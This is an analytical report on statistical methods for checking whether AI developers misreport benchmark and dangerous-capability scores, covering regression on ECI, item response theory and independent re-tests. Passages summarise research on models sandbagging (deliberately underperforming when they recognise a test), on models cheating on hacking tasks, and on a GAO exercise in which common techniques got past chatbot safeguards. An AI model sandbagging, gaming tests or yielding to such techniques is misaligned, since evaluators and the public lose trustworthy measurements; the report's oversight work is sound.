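The table pairs ECI values from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* with public CyBench scores for six models that xAI did not make. The first five scores come from the *Cybench Leaderboard* run by Princeton HAL, a university project that runs its own tests of AI agents. The last comes from TakeOverBench, a website that collects scores on dangerous-capability tests.

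| Model | ECI | CyBench score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.1 | 20.0 |
| o1-preview | 135.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137.2 | 17.5 |
| o3-mini | 141.0 | 25.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.6 | 17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.4 | 55.0 |

Regression on the logits gives a slope of 0.110 and a difficulty of 149.5. Grok 4's ECI is 147.4, so its predicted score is

1/(1 + e^(0.110 × 2.1)) ≈ 44%.

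xAI reported 43%. On the logit scale, the standard error of the prediction is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (C − C̄)²/Σ(Cᵢ − C̄)²),

where s is the typical scatter of the models around the line, n is the number of models and C̄ is their average ability. Here s is 0.49 and the standard error is 0.65. The standardised residual is −0.08, so Grok 4 scored almost exactly what its ability predicts.

The prediction matched Grok 4's score partly by luck. With only six models, the 95% prediction interval runs from 12% to 83%, so xAI could have reported 20% without triggering the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also determines most of the slope. Without it, the prediction falls to 21%, half of Grok 4's score.

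The ability estimates matter just as much. HAL ran o3-mini at medium effort, but the ECI in the table is for high effort. The ECI for Claude 3.7 Sonnet assumes extended reasoning, which HAL's listing doesn't mention. An older table in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives separate values for different settings. With the closest matches from that table, the prediction rises to 63% and the residual becomes −1.3. Grok 4 is still well within the interval, but an investigator free to choose between the tables could make xAI's score look normal or rather low.

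Adding models would narrow the interval, but even with an unlimited number of models and the same scatter, it would still run from about 23% to 67%. Chance alone would produce more than half of that scatter on a test with only 40 tasks, so adding tasks would help more than adding models.

### How accurate the predictions are

The idea became popular in 2024, when Ruan and colleagues published "observational scaling laws", which predict a model's scores from its results on other benchmarks. They found that a single underlying factor explained about 80% of the variation in scores. *Safetywashing* (2024) reported that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined closely tracked general capability. Its measures of weaponisation risk had a significant negative correlation with capability, presumably because more capable models know more that would help someone make a weapon and so count as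 less safe.

Ho, Denain and colleagues developed the method behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They fitted logistic curves to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The curves explained an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures overstate how well the method predicts new scores, because the researchers measured the fit on the same scores they used to fit the curves.

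A better test is to predict scores that weren't used to fit the curve. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) took 38 models and six general benchmarks, fitted curves to the older models, and predicted the scores of the newer ones. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points when they estimated ability from the other five benchmarks, 8.0 when they used ratings from people who compare chatbots' answers, 10.2 with the computing power spent on training, and 14.6 with only the release date.

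None of those six benchmarks tests hacking or dangerous biology. If CyBench were equally predictable, a prediction error of 6.8 points and a chance error of about 8 points would combine to about 10 points. An honestly reported score could then fall 20 points below the prediction, about the same as the limit implied by the scatter in the worked example. A developer that understated its CyBench score by 10 points would therefore usually go undetected.

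Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that the best agents would score between 55% and 66% on CyBench in January 2026, depending on elicitation. By April, Claude Mythos Preview had essentially saturated the test, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The forecasters had warned that their estimates might be too low because they left out the effect of letting models think for longer. Their error reflects the risk of predicting ability from a date more than a weak link between ability and hacking scores. An investigator can avoid that risk by using a model's measured ability.

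Newer work suggests that a single number for general ability is not quite enough to predict scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two underlying factors capture the dominant variation in an 84-by-133 table of public scores, and used them to fill in missing entries. It warns that future models may not follow the same pattern. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a thesis, separates a model's size from its capabilities and predicts scores on unfamiliar data better than the observational scaling laws do.

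Epoch AI now publishes a separate index for hacking, the Cyber ECI. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch added 34 to build the new one. A model with a Cyber ECI far below its general ECI does worse at hacking than its other scores predict, so the gap can be used as a ready-made residual. Mythos Preview stands out in the opposite direction. In June 2026, Epoch estimated that it was 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead.

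The Cyber ECI has two weaknesses for this purpose. Many of its inputs come from developers' own system cards, so a developer that understated its hacking scores would also lower the index. Epoch also rescales each domain index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, which would hide a growing understatement of hacking scores by every developer. Epoch's other domain indexes cover mathematics and software engineering, so an investigator has to build the curve from scratch to predict a virology score.

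Flawed test questions can make every strong model look suspicious. Epoch found that about 5% of CyberGym's task descriptions were too vague, and the paper on ExploitGym, another hacking test, estimated that only 60% to 70% of the test's vulnerabilities could be exploited in the intended way. Epoch therefore treats 95% and 65% as the highest possible scores on the two tests. An investigator who fitted a curve that rises to 100% would predict scores that no model could reach.

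### How selective reporting distorts the ability estimate

A developer that publishes only its most flattering general benchmarks makes its model look more capable than it is. This raises the model's predicted dangerous-capability score, so an honestly reported score looks too low. In the worked example, overestimating Grok 4's ECI by 5 points would raise its predicted CyBench score from 44% to 58%. The problem comes from differences in how much developers inflate their models' ability. If they all inflated it by the same amount, the fitted curve would shift too and the predictions would stay the same.

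Epoch AI acknowledges that developers might cherry-pick the scores used to calculate its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It reduces the effect by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which appear whether or not the model does well. It also sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks. A model tuned this way would have an inflated ECI, so its dangerous-capability scores could fall below the prediction even if the developer reported them honestly.

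*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which covers only 10.3% of the possible pairs of configuration and benchmark. If a developer reports four similar coding tests and one science test, and each benchmark counts equally, the resulting estimate of general ability mostly reflects coding.

Lin and Lin reduced this effect by giving less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. When they added copies of existing benchmarks to the data, models moved by an average of 0.63 places in the ranking, compared with 1.95 under equal weights. But the correction could give a skill too little weight when developers reported different subsets of a group of similar tests. If a developer reported only one of the four coding tests, coding would get a quarter of its intended weight for that model. Calculating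 the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks its developer reported, fixed this problem.

Discarding most of the data is a poor remedy because it can make predictions less accurate. When Lin and Lin replaced a curated set of ten benchmarks with the full collection, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings on unseen benchmarks rose from 0.804 to 0.839. They did not test whether developers choose benchmarks that favour their own models. An investigator can check this by comparing two estimates of each model's ability, one from developers' scores and one from outsiders' scores. The estimate from outsiders' scores is safer to use in the residual test.

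### Checking individual answers

A total score can hide an unusual pattern of right and wrong answers. Suppose a model of a certain ability should answer four questions correctly with probabilities of 90%, 70%, 30% and 10%. Its expected total is two. If it gets the two easy questions right and the two hard ones wrong, the probability of that exact pattern is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 40%. If it gets the two hard ones right and the two easy ones wrong, the probability is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.09%. Both patterns give a total of two, but a model that can solve the hard questions could probably have solved the easy ones.

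Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams, extends this to hundreds of questions. It uses the logistic curve again, with a difficulty and slope for each question instead of each benchmark. A "person-fit" statistic then measures how improbable the whole pattern is:

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)],

where x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the predicted probability of a right answer. The investigator subtracts the expected value of l and divides by its standard deviation. A strongly negative result means that the pattern doesn't fit the model's estimated ability.

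Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested whether this method can catch "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately changes its performance because it is being tested. They used 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse such requests. The researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should behave as cautiously as possible. Some models received this instruction for every request, some for only one category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the cutoff so that the test would flag 10% of ordinary models.

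At that false-positive rate, the test flagged 80% to 100% of the runs in which the model changed its behaviour selectively, but only 35% of those in which it was more cautious throughout, because the answers looked like those of a model that was simply more cautious. A 40-request comparison with an earlier estimate of the same model's behaviour caught 84% of these uniformly cautious runs. The two checks together caught 94% to 97% of sandbagging runs of every kind, but using both also produces the false alarms of both.

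These results may not carry over to dangerous-capability tests. The models in the experiment refused more requests, which is easier than giving believable wrong answers to virology questions. They also followed a simple instruction, and the researchers note that a model trained to evade detection could be harder to catch. Comparing a model with its earlier behaviour is less useful when the model is new, because it has no history and should differ from its predecessor.

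A person-fit test would usually miss weak elicitation that lowers performance on every question. It would more easily catch a developer that disabled a tool needed for one type of task. But a cost limit set in good faith could produce a similar pattern, because a model that runs out of time fails long tasks even if they are easy.

Outsiders rarely have the task-by-task results they need for these checks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* publishes results for eight models on each of its 40 tasks, which is too few models to estimate the tasks' difficulty and slope reliably. Even with up to 192 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got unstable estimates until they added statistical constraints. OpenAI reports whether its models pass each of its 15 cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack, but the ranges are private, so outsiders can't collect other models' results for comparison.

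### Innocent explanations for a low score

If filtered training data explains a gap, the low scores should appear mainly on tests of the filtered knowledge and should persist when an outsider with full access tries hard to bring out the missing skills. A model that does badly on multiple-choice questions about viruses but well on long virology tasks would not fit this explanation.

Specialisation can cause a gap between predicted and actual scores without any filtering. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Epoch's Greg Burnham, whom Ho and colleagues cite, calls this second factor, after general ability, "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. If newer Claude models share this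 profile, it could explain part of Claude Opus 5's 12-point deficit against Grok 4.6 on virology, because many of those questions contain images. An investigator can allow for specialisation by adding a second ability to the regression, or by comparing image questions only with other image tests.

Refusals can cause much larger gaps. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a test of finding and fixing software flaws that is unrelated to CyBench, counts refusals as failures. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4%, well below the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at 75.5%. A separate entry for Opus 5.5 marked "CVP", which probably had fewer restrictions, scored 74.6%. GPT-6 Astra scored only 41.1%, although OpenAI had rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, its most serious warning. Refusals probably explain the low score, since Astra's runs averaged about 4 minutes, compared with 12 for GPT-6 Sol,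 which scored 78.0%. A residual test on these scores would flag Astra as suspiciously weak at cybersecurity.

Some blocks are harder to notice because the model never receives the request. *FUSE* (2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse and separated the models' own refusals from requests that the provider's servers silently dropped. The rate of dropped requests reached 78.6%. Developers usually remove at least some safeguards for their own tests, so these blocks mostly affect the rival models that an investigator uses to fit the curve. If outsiders tested those rivals through public services, the rivals' scores will be too low. The prediction will then be too low as well, and a developer's understated score could look normal.

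A model that recognises a dangerous-capability test may also do worse on purpose, even if its developer tested it honestly. This produces a clear residual only if the model holds back specifically on dangerous subjects, because underperforming on every test would lower its estimated general ability too and leave little or no residual. Re-running the same test may not help, because the model could recognise it again. Evidence from ordinary use is more informative. After Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations rose to 262% above the 2025 baseline in May 2026. Epoch cautions that much of the increase may reflect higher spending on the search, but a model hiding most of its hacking skill would be unlikely to help produce such a result. If a model underperforms because it recognises a test, the developer has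 not misreported the score, but the published score still understates the danger.

Mixing up model versions can also create a false gap. Outsiders first compared GPT-5.5 with an early snapshot of Mythos Preview and found similar hacking skills. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Combining the early snapshot's hacking scores with the later version's general scores would have produced an apparent shortfall in hacking ability.

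### Grok 4.1's lower CyBench score

xAI reported in November 2025 that Grok 4.1 scored 0.39 on CyBench, down from 0.43 for Grok 4. A newer model that gets worse at hacking is what an investigator might expect to see if a developer were understating its scores. But on 40 tasks the standard error of each score is about 8 percentage points, so a fall of 4 points is no anomaly.

Both models attempted the same 40 tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than two separate tests would, but not precise enough to distinguish the fall from chance. Even if the models had differed on only two tasks, both solved only by Grok 4, the fall would be 5 points with a standard error of 3.4. The regression in the worked example supports the same conclusion, because Grok 4.1's standardised residual is −0.3 if it is about as able as Grok 4.

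The rest of the card doesn't suggest a policy of lowering scores. Of the nine biology, chemistry and cybersecurity scores that xAI lists for both models, six rose, one stayed the same and two fell. Grok 4.1's score for cybersecurity knowledge on WMDP rose from 0.79 to 0.84. Refusals are an unlikely cause of the lower CyBench score, because xAI says it removed its safeguards for these tests. Filtered training data doesn't explain the lower score well either. xAI mentions filtering for "data quality and safety", but the model's scores on dangerous knowledge held steady or improved.

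The other fall was larger. Grok 4 scored 0.47 on BioLP-bench, well above the human baseline of 0.38, but Grok 4.1 scored 0.37. xAI doesn't give the number of questions. If the two scores were independent, the difference would be statistically significant only with about 185 questions or more. Another model grades the answers on this test, so a stricter grader could also have lowered the score. xAI dropped BioLP-bench from its next card, so there is no later score for checking whether the fall was real.

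## Repeating reported tests independently

Rerunning a reported test is a more precise check than predicting its score from the model's general ability, because the prediction can be off by 20 points even when the reported result is honest. However, rerunning works only if the outsider follows the developer's procedure closely.

### The procedure and the access it needs

An outsider starts by matching the developer's setup, including the model version, reasoning effort, prompt, tools, questions and grading rule. For an advertised score, this takes ordinary paid access to the model and a full description of the test, but developers and test makers often don't provide that description. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi, 2026) audited eight papers on tests for agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) and found that none fully specified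 the software environment in which the test runs.

Repeating a dangerous-capability test also requires the questions, which are often private, and a version of the model without safeguards. Even a government may get only part of what it needs. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their external filters switched off, but the models still had their trained tendency to refuse.

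The grading rule needs particular care because models sometimes cheat. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK AI Security Institute tested five models for cheating on hacking tasks, and all five cheated. Two honest testers with different rules for cheating could reach results that differ by a factor of more than 20. LayerLens' *The Score on the Box* gives METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can handle as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards the attempts with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

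The next step is to repeat the test, which requires only money. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 runs of the same 95 tool-use tasks with the same setup. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Some of this variation came from the grader, a model that wrote new marking criteria for every run. With that much variation, two single runs would differ by more than 10 points about one time in five. If the developer and an outside tester each averaged ten runs, the standard error of the difference between their scores would fall from 7.6 points to 2.4.

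Comparing answers question by question makes the check more precise, but the developer has to publish the model's individual answers. Suppose the developer's run got 170 of 198 questions right and the outsider's got 164, a gap of 3.0 points. Treating the runs as two separate samples gives the gap a standard error of 3.6 points. If the published answers show that the developer's run alone got 10 questions right and the outsider's alone got 4, comparing by question lowers the standard error to 1.9 points. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for marking a set of answers under two grading rules.

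Finally, the outsider varies any settings that reasonable testers might choose differently and checks where the reported score falls in the resulting range. This requires control over the prompt and tools, and a budget for many more runs. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing the prompt and temperature moved an open OpenAI model's average score on GPQA Diamond between 74% and 80%, a difference that chance could explain on a test of 198 questions. Agent tests are more sensitive to their setup. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold (the software that runs the agent) changed scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

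### When the outsider's elicitation is weaker

A developer usually knows better than anyone how to get good results from its model. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests. Without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. An outsider who had used a generic prompt could have wrongly accused Z.ai of inflating its score.

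Technical faults can have the same effect. Epoch AI found that some hosts of open-weight models cut answers short or returned empty ones, and that one host ran every test at the same reasoning effort because it never received the requested setting. Connection problems can also force testers to change their method. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after timeouts.

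Careful testers look for faults in their own setup by first trying to reproduce a known score. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, and Epoch describes it as a routine and laborious part of testing open models. This is sensible, but it weakens the re-test as a check on the developer, because testers will look for mistakes in their setup when their score is low and probably stop looking once it matches. Some inflated scores could therefore survive because the tester kept adjusting the setup until the results agreed. Testers could reduce this risk by publishing their first score and listing every later correction.

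On a dangerous-capability test, outside testers who use weak elicitation tend to miss bias rather than raise a false alarm. Suppose a model could score 60% with full effort and its developer reports 50%. An outsider who gets 45% will see no sign of understatement. A much higher outside score would be strong evidence that the developer's elicitation was too weak, provided the setups match, but a lower score does little to show whether the developer tried hard enough.

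### Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond

Epoch compared its own GPQA Diamond scores with published ones for eight developers, using the best-performing model it had tested from each. It divided each gap by the standard error of its own score to get a z-statistic.

| Model | Published (%) | Epoch (%) | Epoch's standard error | Gap | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
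| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | −0.06 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

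None of the gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation seems to be rare. But a single comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least 2.8 standard errors, or about 6 to 9 points here. If a developer had added 4 points to its score, the comparison would probably have missed it.

Mistral's figure should be left out of a combined comparison because it came from an outside evaluator. The other seven published scores average 1.1 points above Epoch's, and six of them are higher. If each score were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch's, at least six of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time.

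Epoch's standard errors are also too large for comparing its scores with the developers'. They include uncertainty from which questions are on the test, but Epoch and the developers used the same questions. An unusually hard set would lower both scores and leave the gap between them unchanged.

For example, suppose a model always answers 70% of the questions correctly, always fails 10%, and gets the other 20% right half the time. Its expected score is 80%. If Epoch and the developer each average eight runs, the usual method gives each score a standard error of 2.4 points, nearly all of it from the choice of questions. Only the uncertain 20% can make the two averages differ, so the standard error of the gap is

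√(2 × 0.20 × 0.25/(198 × 8)) ≈ 0.008,

or 0.8 points. The smallest gap that the comparison could reliably detect would fall from about 7 points to about 2.

The seven gaps fit this explanation. Their standard deviation is only 1.0 point, while Epoch's standard errors average 2.7 points. If Epoch's standard errors described the error in the gaps, the gaps would agree this closely only about 1% of the time. The average gap is 1.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.1 based on the actual scatter, so it probably isn't due to chance.

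Developers could have scored slightly higher without inflating their results if they chose settings that suited their models better. Epoch used each model's default temperature and left the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, empty. Epoch acknowledges that its comparison can't detect a systematic error in its own method. The 1.1-point gap is only about two questions out of 198, so these seven developers reported this test fairly accurately on average.

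### A larger comparison with looser matching

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), by research fellow Sam Donahue, compared 194 pairs of scores, each with one from a developer and one from an outsider. The developers' scores averaged 5.0 points higher (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). The project found no significant difference between US and Chinese developers, but it gives p = 0.29 for that comparison on its home page and p = 0.13 in *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026).

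The extra bias could easily come from mismatched setups. SPAR's *How We Built This* says that a language model matched model and test names and helped judge whether the methods agreed. It sorts pairs into three quality levels, the lowest of which is for explicitly different methods. It doesn't make clear whether the 194 include that level. It also presents a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which is hard to reconcile with 5.0. Donahue's own audit found 27 problems with the method, including a tendency to select reasoning versions of models, which could create false gaps if the two scores used different reasoning settings.

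Epoch's sample is much smaller, but its matching is easier to check. Donahue's average also covers 15 tests, some of which may be more sensitive to settings than GPQA Diamond, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other.

### Where a score falls among reasonable prompts

In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tried the last step of the procedure on text-embedding models, which convert text into numbers so that software can search or sort it. They had language models write about 40 suitable prompts for each of 11 datasets, checked the prompts by hand, and ran six embedding models with all of them. They compared the results with the scores on MTEB, a public leaderboard that uses one prompt per task.

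Most models' leaderboard scores were above the median score for the plausible prompts. Some were far below it, including those of the BGE models on three datasets, so the default prompts didn't always raise a model's score. The choice of prompts could still change the ranking. One BGE model rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and the other models kept their defaults.

The researchers compare this to p-hacking, in which a scientist tries several analyses and publishes the one that works. They add that it need not be deliberate, because a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development. The model may also have been trained on similar wording, in which case unfamiliar prompts would understate what users get when they follow the instructions. The models were small and some of the leaderboard's prompts came from the makers of the tasks, so the results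 don't measure how often the developers of large chatbots choose favourable prompts.

An investigator could apply the same idea to several advertised scores from one developer. If the developer had picked its prompts arbitrarily, each score would be about equally likely to fall above or below the median. On 11 unrelated tests, at least nine scores would fall above the median about 3% of the time.

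In dangerous-capability tests, a developer is supposed to search for the prompts and tools that bring out the model's best performance, so the score from a thorough test should be near the top of the outsider's range. A score at the median would suggest weak elicitation, though it would be reassuring if the developer were advertising the result.

### Large gaps in mathematics and chat scores

The best-known discrepancy concerns FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems created by Epoch. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved 25.2% of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Most rival models scored around 2%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%.

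Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computation or a different set of problems. *Nobody's perfect OpenAI o3 o4 reasoning models have some kinks* quotes Epoch contrasting an early set of 180 problems with a later one of 290. The change of problems can't explain the whole gap if the later set contained the earlier one. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers, so o3 would have scored about 16% on the later set even if it had failed all 110 additional problems.

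Another test suggests that the model itself changed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports the nonprofit's own tests of the December preview and the released model on a set of puzzles. The preview scored 76% with limited computing effort and 88% with much more. The released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. Selective reporting by OpenAI can't explain that drop, because ARC Prize ran both tests. OpenAI confirmed that it had released a different model and that users couldn't get the computing effort available to the preview. The December FrontierMath score was therefore probably genuine, but it came from a system that customers never received.

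ARC Prize also had to decide how to handle missing answers. At high effort, o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. Counting the missing answers as failures would have lowered the score to about 30%. ARC Prize published neither figure on its leaderboard, because the puzzles that o3 answered first tended to be easier.

The gap for the smaller o3-mini is harder to explain. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32% of FrontierMath at high effort with a Python tool, while Epoch got 11%. Epoch offered explanations similar to those for o3 and said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods. An outsider trying to settle the matter now would need the old problems as well as the old model, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced a new version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42%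 of the problems.

Epoch AI is not a fully independent tester of OpenAI's models on FrontierMath. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and has the solutions to all but 50. The held-out solutions allow a check, because a model trained on the other solutions should do worse on the held-out problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, in the three easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems to which OpenAI had solutions and 42% of those held out. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems to which OpenAI had solutions and 55% of those held out. Neither difference is significant, and the second goes against the idea that access helped.

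*Nobody's perfect OpenAI o3 o4 reasoning models have some kinks* reports that Meta admitted in 2025 to promoting scores for a different version of a model from the one available to developers. The model was Llama 4 Maverick, and the scores came from LMArena, which ranks chatbots by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. Epoch tested the model directly on GPQA Diamond, where its gap of 2.8 points was the largest of the seven but well within Epoch's margin of error.

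*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test many private variants on LMArena and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 before launching Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest-scoring one would on average score about two standard errors above its true level. Collecting new votes on that same variant would remove the advantage, because the luck would not repeat. If the released version were a different model, testing it instead would mix this effect with any real difference between the two.

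### Reproducing a score without endorsing the claim

Two CAISI reports from 2026 show how a developer can report an accurate score and still give too favourable an impression of its model. In May, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model level with American models released about two months earlier, whereas CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. But CAISI had reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond result, so it had no reason to think that score was false.

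The difference came largely from which tests each side used. CAISI chose its set in advance and included some whose questions are not public. DeepSeek V4 scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6's 91%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%. DeepSeek may have selected tests that suited its model, or the model may have trained on material related to public tests. Repeating a public test can't detect either problem, and a model that has memorised the answers will do just as well the second time.

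In July, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's results for GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics test. It did not print Z.ai's figures beside its own, so readers have to look them up to calculate any gap. CAISI's standard error for GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond was 2.0 points, so a "reproduced" result could still differ from Z.ai's by a few points.

CAISI's own choices can bias a comparison too. It warns that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and limits on the model's output. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda and cites independent measurements in which the gap between US and Chinese models has stayed roughly constant. Choosing the tests beforehand prevents CAISI from picking them by their results, but that choice can still be biased.

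### Dangerous capabilities and safeguards

Outside organisations have done much less to repeat developers' dangerous-capability scores. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 and refused none of 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on software. But Z.ai published no results on hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI's findings can't show that Z.ai misreported anything.

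SecureBio's tests of o1 and o3, described earlier, used a harder question format than OpenAI's, so they couldn't show whether OpenAI had marked its own test correctly. The UK AI Security Institute's study of cheating measured behaviour that a capability score may not reflect. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were in hours of work, METR's own scale, and changed greatly depending on how cheating was treated.

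Scores on the same test aren't always comparable. Anthropic once wrote that its scores were "not directly comparable to METR's reported scores". *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* assumes Anthropic's elicitation was worse and argues the company should explain the difference. Without an explanation, an outsider can't tell how much of any gap in scores comes from the test setup.

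The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. *Artificial Intelligence*, its report released on 18 November 2026, describes how investigators posed as ordinary users and tried to obtain plans for attacks on people or the electrical grid. The safeguards on all four products initially blocked the requests, but common techniques got past them. Within 12 hours, each product had provided information that GAO considered viable. GAO checked the plans by consulting experts and visiting sites, but did not carry them out.

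*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that GAO tested each product on only one scenario and did not identify which results belonged to which company. The tests therefore can't rank the developers or show that a particular system card was wrong. They also measured something different from a refusal rate. OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the exercise and judged that only three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy. But a persistent user may need only a few bad answers, so a high refusal rate and GAO's result could both be accurate.

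Of the outside tests described here, only Epoch's seven comparisons on GPQA Diamond compare a developer's published score with a closely matched re-run that has an error estimate. All seven concern advertised scores. CAISI's reproductions for DeepSeek and Z.ai could add two more on the same test once someone compares the figures. None of the dangerous-capability or safeguard tests repeats a developer's result closely enough to measure bias.

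CAISI has much of what is needed to compare a developer's reported score with an independent one. It ran ExploitBench, a public test of how well models build attacks on browser software, on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with external filters off. Its standard errors were about 1 point. If a developer ran the same test with the same settings and similar precision, comparing the two scores could reliably detect a bias of about 4 points.

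## How large a bias a small record can reveal

Without matched re-tests of dangerous-capability scores, an investigator has to rely mostly on what developers publish. That record is small, and its size determines how large a bias must be for a statistical test to detect it.

### Counting results on each side of a limit

In the caliper test, if honest results are equally likely to fall just below a limit or just above it, the chance that at least nine of ten fall below is 11/1,024, or 1.1%. The chance that at least eight do is 56/1,024, or 5.5%, so with ten results, a single score can determine whether the result is significant at the usual 5% level.

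Suppose that developers push some of their results from just above a limit to just below it. If they move 40% of the results that should have landed above, 70% of all the results near the limit will fall below it. If they move 20%, the share below will be 60%. To have 80% power at the 5% level, the test needs about

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5)]²

results, where q is the share below. That is 37 results if q is 70% and about 150 if q is 60%. The next table gives the exact power for records of different sizes.

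| Results near a limit | Number below needed for a flag | Power if 60% fall below | Power if 70% fall below | Power if 90% fall below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 5% | 12% | 53% |
| 10 | 9 | 5% | 15% | 74% |
| 13 | 10 | 17% | 42% | 97% |
| 37 | 24 | 33% | 81% | over 99% |
| 150 | 86 | 77% | over 99% | over 99% |

Anthropic's cards yielded 13 usable results, but only six were within one standard error of a limit, so the top row applies. With six results, the test reaches 80% power only if results fall below their limits about 96% of the time. To reach that rate, a developer would have to move 93% of the results that should have crossed. Anthropic took about nine months and seven models to produce those six results. At that pace, it would need more than four years to produce 37 such results, and it has since put less weight on numerical limits.

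Researchers in other fields sometimes run the test on even fewer results. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) includes a caliper test with three results near the cutoff. Its estimate of −0.167 corresponds to one of the three falling on the suspicious side. All three would fall on that side by chance one time in eight, so no outcome could have been statistically significant.

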